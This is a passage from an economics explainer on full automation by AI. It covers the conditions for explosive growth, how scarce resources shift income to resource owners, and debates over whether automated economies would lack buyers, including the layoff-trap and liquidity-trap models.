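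The inventors may not get most of the gains even while they are ahead. Trammell and Patel note that most of the growth made possible by the railways went to the people who bought and sold goods carried by rail, not to the railways' engineers or owners. They think this is the usual pattern, though developers of a new technology still tend to gain more than the average firm. They also expect secret or proprietary technology to make up a growing share of companies' value, which would make pure profit a larger share of owners' income than in the economy of robots and steel.

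In an economy with workers, a monopoly can raise its profit partly at the expense of wages. When nobody earns wages, the extra profit has to come mostly from other owners. A firm that controlled all robot-making could raise the price of a robot from 8 units of steel towards 10. Its return would rise to 43 percent, and the owners of the steel mills would earn almost nothing.

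## Whether growth settles, explodes or is stopped by scarce resources

In the economy of robots and steel, owners who reinvested everything could expand their capital by 25 percent a year indefinitely. The rate was constant because the technology for making robots never improved and the steel mills never ran short of ore or energy. Better technology would speed up growth, perhaps without limit, while scarce resources would eventually slow it.

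### Growth when machines do all the production

An AK economy with fixed technology grows at the constant rate sA − δ, which is saving per unit of capital minus the share of capital that wears out. If a unit of capital produces half a unit of output a year (A = 0.5), owners save half of output (s = 0.5), and a tenth of capital wears out each year (δ = 0.1), then capital grows by 25 − 10 = 15 percent a year.

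If technology improves by 2 percent a year, then after 35 years a unit of capital produces a whole unit of output, and growth has risen to 40 percent. After 70 years, growth is 90 percent. Growth keeps rising in an AK economy because better machines also build more machines. In today's economy the same improvement yields only steady growth, because production still needs people and their number doesn't grow with output.

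Trammell and Korinek show that growth would keep accelerating even if owners saved less as they got richer, provided that savers follow the standard rule, in which η, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value, stays below some ceiling. Growth would also speed up if machines did no research and people went on improving technology at the present pace.

### When machines do the research too

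Economists usually describe research with two opposing forces. More researchers make technology improve faster, but each discovery makes the next one harder to find. If machines take part in both production and research, and the number of people is fixed, a simple model has two equations:

output = A × K^α

growth rate of technology = constant × K^ξ / A^β

Here A is the level of technology and K is the stock of capital. Trammell and Korinek find that growth keeps accelerating, and would reach infinity at a finite date, if

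ξ / (1 − α) > β

The term α is the percentage by which output rises when capital rises by 1 percent. Under competition, it also equals capital's share of income. It is about a third in many models of today's economy and reaches 1 when machines can do all the work of production and nothing else is scarce.

Similarly, the term ξ is the percentage by which technological progress speeds up when capital rises by 1 percent. If machines do all the research, ξ depends on how well they can divide the work. It is 1 if twice as many machines make progress twice as fast, and less than 1 if they duplicate each other's work or have to wait for each other's results.

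The term β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 3, technology that is 1 percent more advanced improves about 3 percent more slowly for the same research effort.

Dividing by 1 − α accounts for a feedback loop in the wider economy. Better technology raises output, owners invest part of the extra output in capital, and that capital raises output again. If capital stays proportional to output, doubling A eventually multiplies capital by 2^(1/(1 − α)). The next table shows how this affects the pace of progress when ξ is 1 and β is 3.

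| Capital's share in production (α) | Increase in capital when technology doubles | Effect of harder ideas | New pace of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 2.8 times | Divides pace by 8 | 0.35 times the old pace |
| 2/3 | 8 times | Divides pace by 8 | Unchanged |
| 0.8 | 32 times | Divides pace by 8 | 4 times the old pace |

In the top row, each advance makes the next one slower, so growth fades unless the population grows. In the middle row, the two forces cancel and growth is constant. In the bottom row, each advance speeds up the next, so growth accelerates. When α is 1, the left side of the condition is infinite, so growth explodes however hard ideas become to find, as long as capital contributes something to research.

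The values in the table come from an estimate by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, which Trammell and Korinek cite, that the ratio of research returns to β is about one third for the American economy. At that ratio, automating research while production still depended on people would not sustain growth on its own. It would only raise the long-run growth rate of technology from one third of the population growth rate to one half of it.

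But the ratio varies widely between industries. It is about 5 for semiconductors, assuming they gained nothing from research elsewhere, and above 1 for software. An economy whose progress depended mainly on chips and software could therefore explode even if people still worked in its factories. If AI software were as efficient as a human brain, the Nvidia chips that existed in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers. That stock of chips has been doubling about every ten months. These virtual researchers could produce a burst of discovery, including the discoveries needed to automate production, even if the burst could not have lasted by itself.

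If the first doubling of output takes 20 years and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before, output becomes infinite after 40 years. No economy can produce an infinite amount, so something the model leaves out must break this pattern before then. The condition is better read as a test of whether growth is speeding up at a given moment than as a forecast of infinite output.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) extends the condition to several kinds of research, where advances in one aid the others. In the paper's simulation, full automation of software research and 5 percent automation in other sectors lead to explosive growth within six years.

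Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, try to measure the feedback loop in AI research, in which better models help produce the next ones. They use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI. For progress to accelerate without more computing or staff, each extra point on the index would have to raise the productivity of AI research by at least 15 percent. Based on how much AI speeds up engineers' work, they roughly estimate that each point has raised it by about 9 percent since coding agents appeared, and that this figure is rising.

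Even a loop that starts above the threshold might not stay there. Suppose training a model requires two processes that use equal amounts of computing, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduced the computing for that process to zero, the total would fall only by half. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt. They also point out that AI might get much better at improving algorithms without getting much better at the rest of the economy's work, in which case output would hardly accelerate.

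### Why Restrepo finds no explosion

Restrepo also lets machines do all of production and research, and yet his economy settles down to constant growth. In the long run,

growth of output = growth of computing × (1 + 1/β)

If computing grows by 30 percent a year and β is 3, knowledge grows by 10 percent a year, because each 1 percent increase in knowledge means that 3 percent more research is needed to keep knowledge growing at the same rate. Output then grows by 40 percent a year, with 30 percentage points coming from having more computers and 10 from knowing how to use them better.

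An economy that put all its computing into production would grow by 30 percent, and one that put it all into science would grow by 10 percent. Dividing computing between the two does better than either. Restrepo calculates that, with impatience of 4 percent and an η of 2, the best split would give science a larger share at first and eventually about 12 percent.

Machines do everything in both Restrepo's model and Trammell and Korinek's, but the results differ because Restrepo takes the growth of computing as given. In his model, computing grows by 30 percent a year however rich the economy becomes.

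Suppose instead that owners spend a constant share of output on new computers, and that computers do not wear out or become more expensive. With knowledge growing by 10 percent a year, the same computers produce twice as much after about seven years. Owners can then buy twice as many new computers for each existing one, so computing grows by 60 percent a year instead of 30. Faster growth in computing makes knowledge grow faster, and growth explodes, as Trammell and Korinek's condition implies when α is 1.

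Restrepo accepts the connection, writing that an explosion in growth would require the amount of computing to explode too, but he takes that amount as given. This assumption looks doubtful for the next few years because, as Cunningham and colleagues note, AI companies already use their growing revenue to buy more chips. It becomes more plausible if energy, or something else that money cannot quickly expand, limits how many computers the economy can run.

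### How weak links delay the explosion

Charles Jones's argument about weak links concerns the period before full automation, when the tasks that machines do worst still hold back everything else. Jones and Tonetti put a number on this by asking what would happen if machines became infinitely productive at some tasks and nothing else changed. If the economy spends a share x of its income on those tasks, output is multiplied by

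(1 / (1 − x))^(σ/(1 − σ))

where σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Software accounts for about 2 percent of American output. With an elasticity of 0.5, an infinite supply of it would make the country about 2 percent richer. Cognitive work that a person could do remotely might account for a third of output, and an infinite supply of that would raise output by 50 percent. At the elasticity of 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti prefer, the gain is less than 20 percent, but at 0.75 output more than triples.

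They then simulate an economy in which automation produces ideas and ideas produce more automation. If machines improve at the pace of the past 70 years, growth rises only to 2.5 percent a year by 2075. If all machines improve as fast as computers have, growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040, and income becomes infinite around 2060.

Both results depend on whether machines can do the last tasks. If people must always do 3 percent of tasks, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people get better at their work, which Jones and Tonetti assume is 0.5 percent a year. If machines can do everything, growth explodes even in the slower simulation, though much later, so the argument is about how long the transition takes rather than its outcome.

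Jones still holds this view in his latest account, published in the summer of 2026. According to Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), he accepts that AI will probably be the most transformative technology of the modern era but expects it to add only modestly to growth in the medium term.

Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a reply to Jones, predicts growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, compared with 13 percent in the fastest scenario it discusses. The higher forecast rests on the expectation that general-purpose AI will automate tasks much earlier. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) traces most of the disagreement between economists and AI developers to how seriously they take bottlenecks. For the same third of the economy, the formula above gives anything from a gain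 of less than 20 percent to a tripling, depending on an elasticity that nobody has measured for an economy like this.

### Would anyone see it coming?

Nordhaus (2021), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, proposed a way to check. By an economic singularity he meant a boundary after which improvements in computing and AI make growth rise faster and faster. He listed six signs of its approach:

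- Capital replaces labour easily, with an elasticity above 1.
- Productivity growth speeds up.
- Capital's share of income rises.
- Capital grows faster than output.
- Information technology becomes a larger part of the capital stock.
- More productivity growth escapes the standard economic statistics.

Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near. Trammell and Korinek report that repeating his analysis with data up to 2025 does not change the conclusion.

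Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* now updates a revised set of 12 indicators every month. It keeps three of Nordhaus's signs and drops three, two of them because they are hard to measure. The third dropped sign, capital growing faster than output, may point the wrong way. In an AK economy, the ratio of capital to output is 1/A, so it falls as better machines raise A.

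In the update of July 1, 2026, the results were as follows.

| Evidence of a transformation | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Neutral | Growth of output, labour productivity, overall productivity and energy use; capital's share of the supply chain in electronics, and the highest such share in any industry |
| Mild | Real interest rates; electricity generation; information technology's share of business equipment; software's share of software and research assets |
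| Strong | Capital's share of income; the share of software and research in business assets |

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab finds "no decisive evidence" of a transformation. It compares each indicator with the range expected from its behaviour before 2020, and counts a result in the top 5 percent of that range as strong. But it centres the range on the 2010 level, so an indicator that has drifted upwards since then can count as strong without any recent change. The two strong results both continue long upward trends, so they may not reflect a recent change.

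The supply-chain indicators are more relevant to full automation, which would raise capital's share of the price of electronics from about half to 100 percent. That share has been flat or slightly falling.

Neutral readings can't rule out an explosion, though. In Jones and Tonetti's slower simulation, a future with full automation looks the same for about 75 years as one in which some tasks permanently remain human. Trammell and Korinek point out that an explosion that began inside research laboratories might also give little warning, because it would reach the output statistics only after machines started doing much of the production.

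### What a 5 percent resource share does to growth

Machines need energy, metals and somewhere to stand. Owners of natural resources receive less than 5 percent of world income, according to the estimates that Trammell and Korinek use, and that share is not noticeably rising. Suppose production stays fully automated, technology and the supply of resources are fixed, and the resource share is always 5 percent. Then

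output = constant × K^0.95 × (resources)^0.05

Each extra machine now adds a little less than the last, because it has fewer resources to work with. The return on capital is inversely proportional to the capital stock raised to the power 0.05, so capital must grow by a factor of 2^20, or about a million, to halve the return.

The example with 15 percent growth shows how little this slows the economy. Owners still save half of output, and a tenth of capital still wears out each year.

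| Years after full automation | Capital (start = 1) | Growth of capital per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 15% |
| 50 | 310 | 8.8% |
| 100 | 10,700 | 5.7% |
| 220 | About 1 million | 2.5% |
| Limit | 91 million | 0% |

Growth does stop in the end, but only after two centuries in which the economy changes beyond recognition.

If technology also improves, growth need not stop. With a resource share of 5 percent, a steady improvement of 1 percent a year sustains growth of 1/0.05 = 20 percent, compared with 1.5 percent in an economy where capital's share is a third. If machines also do research, growth can still explode with that resource share. With β at 3, this requires only that ξ exceed 0.15.

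Wages do worse than growth. A person who can do the work of one machine earns what one more machine would add to output, so if that amount halves, the wage halves too. Trammell and Korinek find that when people and machines are perfect substitutes, the wage stagnates if technology improves both equally and tends towards zero if it improves only the machines. Wages can still rise if people remain different enough from machines. When resources have a 5 percent share and technology improves only the machines, this requires an elasticity of substitution between people and machines below 20.

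### When nothing can replace the resource

A constant resource share implies that each machine can run on less and less land and energy as capital grows. By year 220 in the table, a million times as much capital runs on the same land and energy, so each machine has about a millionth of what it used to have. Economic models often assume this kind of substitution because it makes the algebra easy, but a smelter needs a minimum amount of energy whatever the price.

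By the figures in Trammell and Korinek, people now use energy at less than one five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight delivers it to the Earth's surface. But if energy use grew as fast as the capital in the table, it would increase five-thousandfold in less than 90 years. Metals may be less of a problem. Even rare earths are common in low concentrations, so an economy with enough energy could keep extracting them.

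If the elasticity of substitution between machines and resources is below 1, resources become a bottleneck. The next table keeps the starting resource share at 5 percent and compares elasticities of 1 and 0.5.

| Capital | Output, elasticity 1 | Output, elasticity 0.5 | Resource share, elasticity 0.5 | Return on capital, elasticity 0.5 (start = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 5% | 100 |
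| 10 | 8.9 | 6.9 | 34% | 48 |
| 100 | 79 | 16.8 | 84% | 2.8 |
| 1,000 | 708 | 19.6 | 98% | 0.04 |

With an elasticity of 0.5, output can never exceed 20 times its starting level, however many machines the owners build. The return on capital halves after a ninefold increase in capital instead of a millionfold one. As machinery becomes more plentiful, nearly all the value of output goes to resource owners, and growth falls towards zero.

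Today's resource share is a poor guide to the end state. The two economies in the table both begin with a resource share of 5 percent, and their output is similar early on. Trammell and Korinek note that most estimates of the elasticity for energy are well below 1 over short periods but rise when firms have longer to adjust. Inventors may also have kept the resource share low by finding ways to use less energy and land for the same output.

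If they keep finding such ways, output can keep growing after machines have become abundant, but only as fast as resource-saving technology improves. Growth would stop accelerating before machines become abundant. Replacing 1 − α with the resource share in the condition for explosive growth shows that growth speeds up only while the resource share is below ξ/β. If ξ is 1 and β is 3, acceleration ends when resource owners receive a third of income. After that, each advance makes the next one slower, even if machines do all the research. If there are only finitely many useful things to discover, technology eventually stops improving.

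### Who is paid when growth stops

An economy that has stopped growing still produces a great deal. Suppose the elasticity is 0.5, a machine initially earns half its cost each year, a tenth of it wears out, and owners refuse to build more machines for a return of less than 4 percent after wear. They stop when there are about 19 times as many machines as at the start. Output is then ten times its original level and goes to three uses:

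- 50 percent is rent for the owners of resources.
- 36 percent replaces worn-out machines.
- 14 percent is interest for the owners of machines.

Some output goes to replacing machines, which only keeps the stock from shrinking, so no one can spend it freely as income. Resource owners receive 78 percent of the rest. If machines became even cheaper to build, their owners would build more of them, and the resource owners' share would move closer to 100 percent.

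The resource owners would be those who own mines, energy sources and land, including land that is valuable mainly for the sunlight that falls on it. Trammell and Patel expect rents to approach all of income as the world runs out of new technologies to discover and fills up with solar panels and robot factories. They think this may be a long way off. The price of a typical American house still buys more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana, which suggests that investors aren't yet bidding for empty land to put solar panels on. (Nobody can move land abroad or produce less of it to avoid a tax, which makes its rent an obvious source of public revenue.)

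Scarce resources are a danger to people with no property in two ways. First, they lower wages. In the example, a worker who does the same job as one machine earns 28% of the starting wage when growth stops.

The second danger is that machine owners may outbid other people for a resource that both machines and people need, as they did for the baker's oven. Suppose an acre can either grow food for one person or hold solar panels that power 50 machines, each of which does as much work as a person. Each machine produces 10 units of output a year and costs 4, including interest and its share of the panels, so its owner can pay up to 6 in rent. The owner of 50 machines can therefore pay up to 300 a year for the acre.

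A farmer has to match that rent, so a year's food costs at least 300. The worker, who produces as much as one machine, earns 10 a year, which buys at most about 12 days of food.

Every market still clears. The owner of the acre can rent it out and buy the food, but someone who owns nothing can't live on a wage.

Trammell and Korinek find that wages tend to zero in one of the cases with scarce resources. They do not discuss subsistence, but wages in that case would eventually fall below any fixed cost of food. How soon this could happen is very uncertain. Machines might make food with much less land than farming requires, and Restrepo expects AI to expand the supply of both land and energy. Either change would lower the price of food relative to wages, but workers would be permanently protected only if food kept getting cheaper at least as fast as wages fell.

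### Which of these economies can last

In an AK economy, the growth rate settles at a constant level and labour's share of income goes to zero. Constant growth requires both fixed technology and unlimited resources.

Explosive growth is never stable in that sense, although income shares can settle while it lasts. Capital's share might stay near 95 percent for decades as growth rises from 15 to 50 percent, and all markets could clear throughout. But the economy could not continue on that path, because it would soon need more energy than the planet receives.

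With finite land and energy, and a finite number of ideas for using them better, only one of the three outcomes is possible in the long run: the economy stops growing. Its growth rate and income shares can then both settle, with most income going to resource owners, and its markets can clear.

An economy with such a limit may not approach it smoothly. *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (2026) studies an economy in which existing knowledge can make further discoveries harder, and finds that research can overshoot. When it does, a large stock of knowledge makes innovation fall sharply, the decline in knowledge makes innovation easier again, and the economy swings around its balanced path instead of settling on it. The model still has human researchers and a growing population, so it shows that research can cause such swings but doesn't predict them for an automated economy.

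By assumption, owners in these growth models turn everything they save into new machines, so a shortage of customers can never arise. The models therefore also leave open whether production could keep running without human buyers.

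## Who would buy the output

A shortage of customers becomes possible once owners can leave part of their income unspent. A popular argument holds that full automation would cause such a shortage and destroy itself. The argument has five steps:

1. Most of what firms sell goes to people who live on wages.
2. When machines take their jobs, these people find no comparable new income.
3. They therefore buy less.
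4. Nobody else buys what they stop buying.
5. Firms' total sales fall, so firms that automate destroy their own market.

In *The Dead Economy Theory*, Owen McGrann (2026) tells the story of a company that replaces much of its workforce with AI and sees its share price rise. The dismissed workers spend less, which hurts the businesses they bought from, and some of those businesses turn to AI to save money too. The first company then loses sales, because its customers were other companies' workers.

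The best-known version is fiction, CitriniResearch's *The Consequences of Abundant Intelligence* (2026), written as an investment memo from June 2028. In it, American unemployment is 10.2 percent, share prices are 38 percent below their peak, and labour's share of output has dropped from 56 to 46 percent in four years. Companies dismiss staff, spend the savings on better AI and dismiss more staff, in a loop with "no natural brake". The memo calls the result "Ghost GDP", output that appears in the national accounts but never circulates through the economy.

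CitriniResearch called this "a scenario, not a prediction", but share prices dipped that week, partly because of the essay, according to Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026). In a rebuttal, the trading firm Citadel Securities said the essay showed ignorance of basic macroeconomics, according to Lichtenberg's summary in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (2026).

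### Where the lost wages go

Economists mostly object to the fourth step, that nobody else buys what workers stop buying. An example from the Citrini memo shows why. A company that used to spend $100 million a year on employees and $5 million on AI now spends $70 million on employees and $20 million on AI. The $30 million its workers lose is still somebody's income, because the AI suppliers receive $15 million more and the other $15 million goes to the company's owners as profit, or to its customers if it cuts its prices.

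Total spending therefore depends on what the new recipients do with the money, and output falls only if they neither spend nor invest some of it. Suppose an economy produces 100 units, and all the income now goes to owners. If they consume 50 and spend 50 on new machines, firms sell everything. Lending the money has the same effect if the borrower spends it. But if owners consume 50, invest 30 and hold 20 as cash, firms sell only 80 and will cut production.

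The economist Brian Albrecht makes this reply in Economic Forces' *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories* (2026), arguing that the national income identity rules out Ghost GDP. He adds that the memo combines a collapse in consumption with an enormous boom in data centres, which would absorb the owners' savings.

The point about data centres is the stronger of the two. Output also equals income in a slump, and in the example above both fall to 80. The identity therefore can't rule out a fall in output, though it does rule out output that never circulates.

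Albrecht argues that prices act as a brake on the loop. When AI makes a service cheaper, people buy more of it or have money left over for something else. The economist Tyler Cowen develops this argument in Marginal Revolution's *Is there an aggregate demand problem in an AGI world?*. He expects remarkable new products to tempt even cautious people to spend. Falling prices would also make the money people already hold worth more, so they could buy more, which economists call the Pigou effect. He also asks where AI companies' revenue would come from if nobody could afford the output.

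The Pigou effect does little for people who have no money, and falling prices make debts harder to repay. In the Citrini memo, Americans owe $13 trillion on mortgages that lenders approved assuming borrowers would keep their salaries. Cowen also concludes that prices must end up at a level where most people can buy a great deal. That doesn't follow, because AI companies could earn their revenue from other companies and a few rich owners.

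The mix of goods sold would change even if total spending held up. Ten owners would buy fewer refrigerators than a thousand households with the same total income, and might spend the money on larger houses, private aircraft or more data centres instead. The refrigerator factory would lose its market, as McGrann describes, while other firms would gain one. According to the Citrini memo, the top 10 percent of earners already account for more than half of American consumer spending, though many of them live on salaries that AI might replace.

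### What if the owners have had enough?

In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* (Imas, 2026), Alex Imas looks for conditions under which automation would make an economy shrink. He begins with an island of 100 workers and 10 owners who live on fish and coconuts. Each owner wants only 10 fish and 10 coconuts a day. If machines take over only the fishing, the workers move to the coconut groves and still earn wages. If machines pick the coconuts too, the workers earn nothing. The owners then buy a total of 200 fish and coconuts a day, although the machines could produce 10,000.

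The workers on this island are hungry, so they have a use for the output but lack the income to buy it. Under von Neumann's rule, anything in excess supply has a price of zero, so the idle machines would rent for nothing. A coconut would then cost only the energy, land and materials needed to pick it. Imas assumes that those inputs stay scarce enough to have a price, so anyone with no income still couldn't buy one.

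His formal model has one main equation:

output = baseline consumption ÷ (1 − share of extra income that people spend)

Baseline consumption is what people would buy whatever their income. It rises when prices fall, but only until people have all they want. The division is there because one person's spending is another's income, and part of that income is spent again.

In his example, workers spend 90 percent of any extra income and owners spend 20 percent. At first workers receive 60 percent of income, so people spend an average of 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 62 percent of extra income. With baseline consumption of 38, output is 38 ÷ 0.38 = 100. AI then cuts prices by 30 percent and workers' share of income to 5 percent. Baseline consumption rises to 40, but people now spend an average of only 23.5 percent of extra income, so output drops to 40 ÷ 0.765, or about 52.

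The same equation gives the labour share below which output would fall, for different increases in baseline consumption.

| Baseline consumption after automation | Output falls if labour's share drops below |
|---|---|
| 38 (unchanged) | 60% |
| 40 | 57% |
| 50 | 43% |
| 60 | 29% |
| 70 | 14% |
| 80 | Output cannot fall |

Imas argues that labour's share of income would usually have to collapse before the economy shrank, but in his own example a drop from 60 to 56 percent would be enough. His conclusion depends on cheaper goods raising baseline consumption substantially, and so on the old question of whether people run out of things to want.

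What happens to savings also matters. In this version of the model they drop out, because Imas sets investment at zero to isolate the effect of consumption. He then adds investment, which starts at 15 percent of output. After automation, more than half of output would have to go into investment to keep output at 100. Normally interest rates would fall until firms wanted to invest that much. If rates can't fall far enough, weak sales discourage investment, the capital stock shrinks, and output ends up at about 37.

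Households in Korinek and Suh's example save 56 percent of output because the return on capital stays high under full automation. Imas considers investment of more than half of output unrealistic. It would be in today's economy, where production still needs people and the return would not stay high.

Imas answers the question in his title with "Probably not". He expects people to keep some kinds of work for a long time, new products to attract the owners' money, and governments to act before output shrinks. He thinks weak demand is more likely to slow growth than to reverse it.

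### Why no firm would hold back

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) explains why competition would drive firms to keep laying off workers even if they could foresee that the layoffs would destroy the market for what they sell.

In their model, N identical firms sell the same product. Replacing a worker who earns w with AI that costs c saves the firm s = w − c. The dismissed worker replaces a fraction η of the lost pay through a new job or benefits. Workers spend a fraction λ of their income on this industry's product, so each layoff costs the whole industry

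ℓ = λ(1 − η)w

in sales. The firms share the industry's sales equally. A firm that dismisses a worker keeps the entire saving but bears only ℓ/N of the lost sales, and its rivals bear the rest.

Each further task is harder to hand over to AI. If a firm has automated a share α of its tasks, fitting AI into the next one costs kα. A firm acting alone stops when s − ℓ/N = kα. If the firms could decide together, they would stop earlier, when s − ℓ = kα. The difference between the two is

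excess automation = ℓ(1 − 1/N) / k

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas give an example in which AI costs 30 percent of the wage, workers spend half their income in the industry, and 30 percent of lost income is replaced. If the wage is 100, a layoff saves the firm 70 and costs the industry 0.5 × 0.7 × 100 = 35 in sales. If k is also 100, the cost of fitting AI into a task ranges from zero for the easiest task to 100 for the hardest.

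| Number of firms | Lost sales per layoff that fall on the firm itself | Share of tasks automated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35 | 35% |
| 2 | 17.5 | 52.5% |
| 20 | 1.75 | 68% |
| Very many | Close to 0 | 70% |

A monopolist bears all the lost sales, so it automates 35 percent of tasks, the same share that competing firms would choose if they decided together. When very many firms decide separately, they automate 70 percent. At 35 percent, each firm's profit is about 6 higher per original worker than if nobody had automated. At 70 percent, the firms save 24.5 per original worker but lose 24.5 in sales, so their profit is the same as if nobody had automated.

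If only one firm automated less, it would still lose sales because of its rivals' layoffs, and it would also give up the savings from automating more. An agreement to automate less would work only if every firm joined. If 10 of 20 firms joined, those 10 would still automate 52.5 percent of their tasks, and each could earn more by leaving.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas therefore propose a tax on each automated task equal to the sales that rivals lose as a result, ℓ(1 − 1/N). With very many firms, this is almost 35. A layoff then saves the firm 35 instead of 70, and the firm stops automating at 35 percent of tasks. A percentage tax on profits would not have this effect, because the most profitable choice before the tax would still be the most profitable after it. The automation tax would shrink if dismissed workers found better jobs. If they earned more than before, layoffs would raise the industry's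 sales, firms would automate too little, and the right policy would be a subsidy.

### How much depends on owners who don't spend

The basic model assumes that owners don't spend their profit on the industry's product, and that the money firms pay to buy and integrate AI isn't spent on the product either. A layoff therefore moves income from people who buy the product to people who don't.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas relax this assumption in an extension where owners spend a fraction h of their profit on the product. If fitting AI into tasks costs nothing, layoffs no longer reduce the industry's sales once h reaches ℓ/s. In the example, ℓ/s is 35/70, so owners would have to spend half of their profit on the product.

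Owner spending reduces automation much less when the model includes the cost of fitting AI in. The number of firms in the formula becomes N(1 − h) + h, which is 10.5 for 20 firms and an h of one half. The firms then automate 67 percent of tasks instead of 68. Even if owners spend 90 percent of their profit on the product, firms still automate 58 percent. The cost of fitting AI in makes the last tasks barely worth automating, so they yield little extra profit for owners to spend, while each layoff still removes 35 of workers' spending. But firms pay that cost to engineers and suppliers, who also buy things.

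The larger problem is that the model covers only one industry. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas argue that this understates the damage, since dismissed workers also buy less from every other industry. They are right about the workers, but owners and suppliers also spend money in other industries, which raises sales there. Total spending in the economy falls only if the people who receive the money spend less of it than the workers did, so the standard reply applies again.

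In the basic model of the trap, firms produce the same amount however much they automate, and the price falls until all of it is sold. Buyers whose income comes from outside the industry get more for their money, but a total of profits and wages leaves out that gain. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge that their measure understates the benefit of cheaper goods when AI produces more than the workers it replaces. It also understates the benefit to outside buyers in the basic model, so the claim that the lost revenue is pure waste is too strong.

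Their result about incentives is more robust. If layoffs do reduce demand, no single firm has a reason to stop laying off workers, even if it sees the danger in advance. They suggest that falling profits during mass layoffs would be a sign of this, since cheaper production normally raises profits.

### When interest rates cannot fall far enough

*Macroeconomic Policies for AI* (Fornaro and Wolf, 2026), a working paper from Universitat Pompeu Fabra, studies the whole economy. In its model, workers spend everything they earn. Owners, a tenth of the population, value wealth itself as well as consumption, so they save a larger share of their income as they get richer.

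In one numerical example, output starts at 100. Workers earn and spend 60, while owners earn 40 and spend it on consumption and new equipment. AI then raises capital's share of income from 40 to 43 percent. If everyone stays employed, output could eventually rise by 10 percent.

Suppose the central bank keeps the inflation-adjusted interest rate unchanged. At that rate, owners are still willing to buy only 40 units' worth of goods and equipment. Workers spend exactly what they earn, so owners have to buy the rest of the output, which is now 43 percent of it. Output therefore falls to 93, where 43 percent of it equals 40. Workers' income drops from 60 to 53 because they receive a smaller share of a smaller total.

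A lower interest rate would prevent this by encouraging owners to consume more and firms to invest more. With the right rate, the same advance in AI produces a boom. At first the rate needs to rise, because firms are buying a lot of equipment. Later, when the investment boom fades and workers' spending remains a smaller share of output, the rate needs to fall below its original level.

Interest rates might not be able to fall far enough to restore demand. People can hold cash, which pays no interest, so they won't lend at rates far below zero. Safe bonds in Fornaro and Wolf's example pay about 5 percentage points less than ordinary investments, which leaves little room to cut. If demand is still too weak when the interest rate reaches its floor, the economy is in a liquidity trap. Unemployment stays high, and firms that expect poor sales invest less, which shrinks the economy's capacity.

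Prices might not act as the brake that Albrecht and Cowen expect. When machines take over tasks, employers need fewer workers at the old wage, and full employment may require lower real wages. Employers rarely cut nominal wages, so real wages can fall only if prices rise. The first years of automation might therefore combine fast productivity growth with a weak labour market and inflation. A central bank that fought the inflation would make unemployment worse.

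Fornaro and Wolf suggest subsidising employment, which lowers firms' costs and gives money to people who spend it. They claim that policy could determine whether there is a slump or a boom, though they don't consider a slump the most likely outcome.

### A slump on the way or a permanent shortage

Ordinary frictions can be enough to cause a slump during the transition. Wages and prices adjust slowly, households have debts they took on when they had jobs, and it takes years to build the factories and data centres that could use the owners' savings. Governments and central banks can shorten such a slump or make it worse. Even if the slump did great harm, it would not mean that a fully automated economy lacks buyers.

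In Fornaro and Wolf's example, the economy is still in a liquidity trap after it has finished adjusting, so a shortage of demand can be permanent in theory. But only 43 percent of tasks are automated at that point. New equipment still needs workers, so its return falls as owners build more, which limits how much they want to build.

Their production function gives a different result if machines do all the tasks. The economy then becomes an AK economy, in which each unit of capital produces about 0.24 units of output a year, however much capital there is. In the example, 15 percent of capital wears out each year, so a new machine returns about 9 percent, compared with the 5.5 percent that capital earned at the start. The interest rate that balances the economy would then be well above zero, so the floor on interest rates would no longer matter. Cowen's objection that a liquidity trap requires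 "a pretty miserable environment for investment" is stronger here than during the transition.

This makes a permanent lack of buyers unlikely under full automation, provided owners keep investing. A machine earns 9 percent only if someone buys what it makes. Consumer goods would be bought by owners who want more than they have, or by other people who are paid by someone. Robots and steel would be bought by other owners who are also expanding. If each of these owners expected the others to stop, the return could disappear without any change in the technology.

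A permanent shortage of demand would therefore require owners who, as a group, want neither more goods nor more machines and give nothing away. Some owners might fit that description, but they would have to receive nearly all the income. A single owner who wanted to build a city on Mars could keep many mines and factories busy without any other customers.

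## Whether machines could trade only with each other

Someone who builds a city on Mars is still a human customer. In the 2016 Slate Star Codex essay *Ascended Economy?*, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander imagined an economy with no human customers. His example is a company that makes batteries for electric cars. Everyone connected with it wants something beyond the business itself, until machines replace them.

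| Person | What they want | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Inventor | To improve people's lives through technology | A program that evolves better batteries |
| Workers | To support their families | Robots |
| Chief executive | A very big yacht | A superintelligent program that runs the business |
| Shareholders | A comfortable retirement | An investment fund run by an algorithm |
| Customer | A car to take her child to soccer practice | Companies whose trucks carry raw materials |

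An ordinary company might well replace the inventor, the workers and the chief executive with machines, because doing so raises profits. But it can't replace its shareholders and customers the same way, because it can't decide on its own who buys its shares or its batteries.

Alexander then supposes that the same thing happens everywhere. Banks run by algorithms lend to companies run by algorithms, which make goods for other such companies. These companies dig mines, build roads and perhaps reach other planets. The economy grows by every usual measure, but he calls it "utterly pointless". He doesn't expect this future, because he thinks superintelligent AI would change the world before anyone could build an economy around it.

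### Whether the loop could keep running

Alexander reduces the idea to two companies. One makes mining robots and needs only steel, while the other makes steel and needs only mining robots. If together they make more than they use up, they can keep trading and growing without any other customers.

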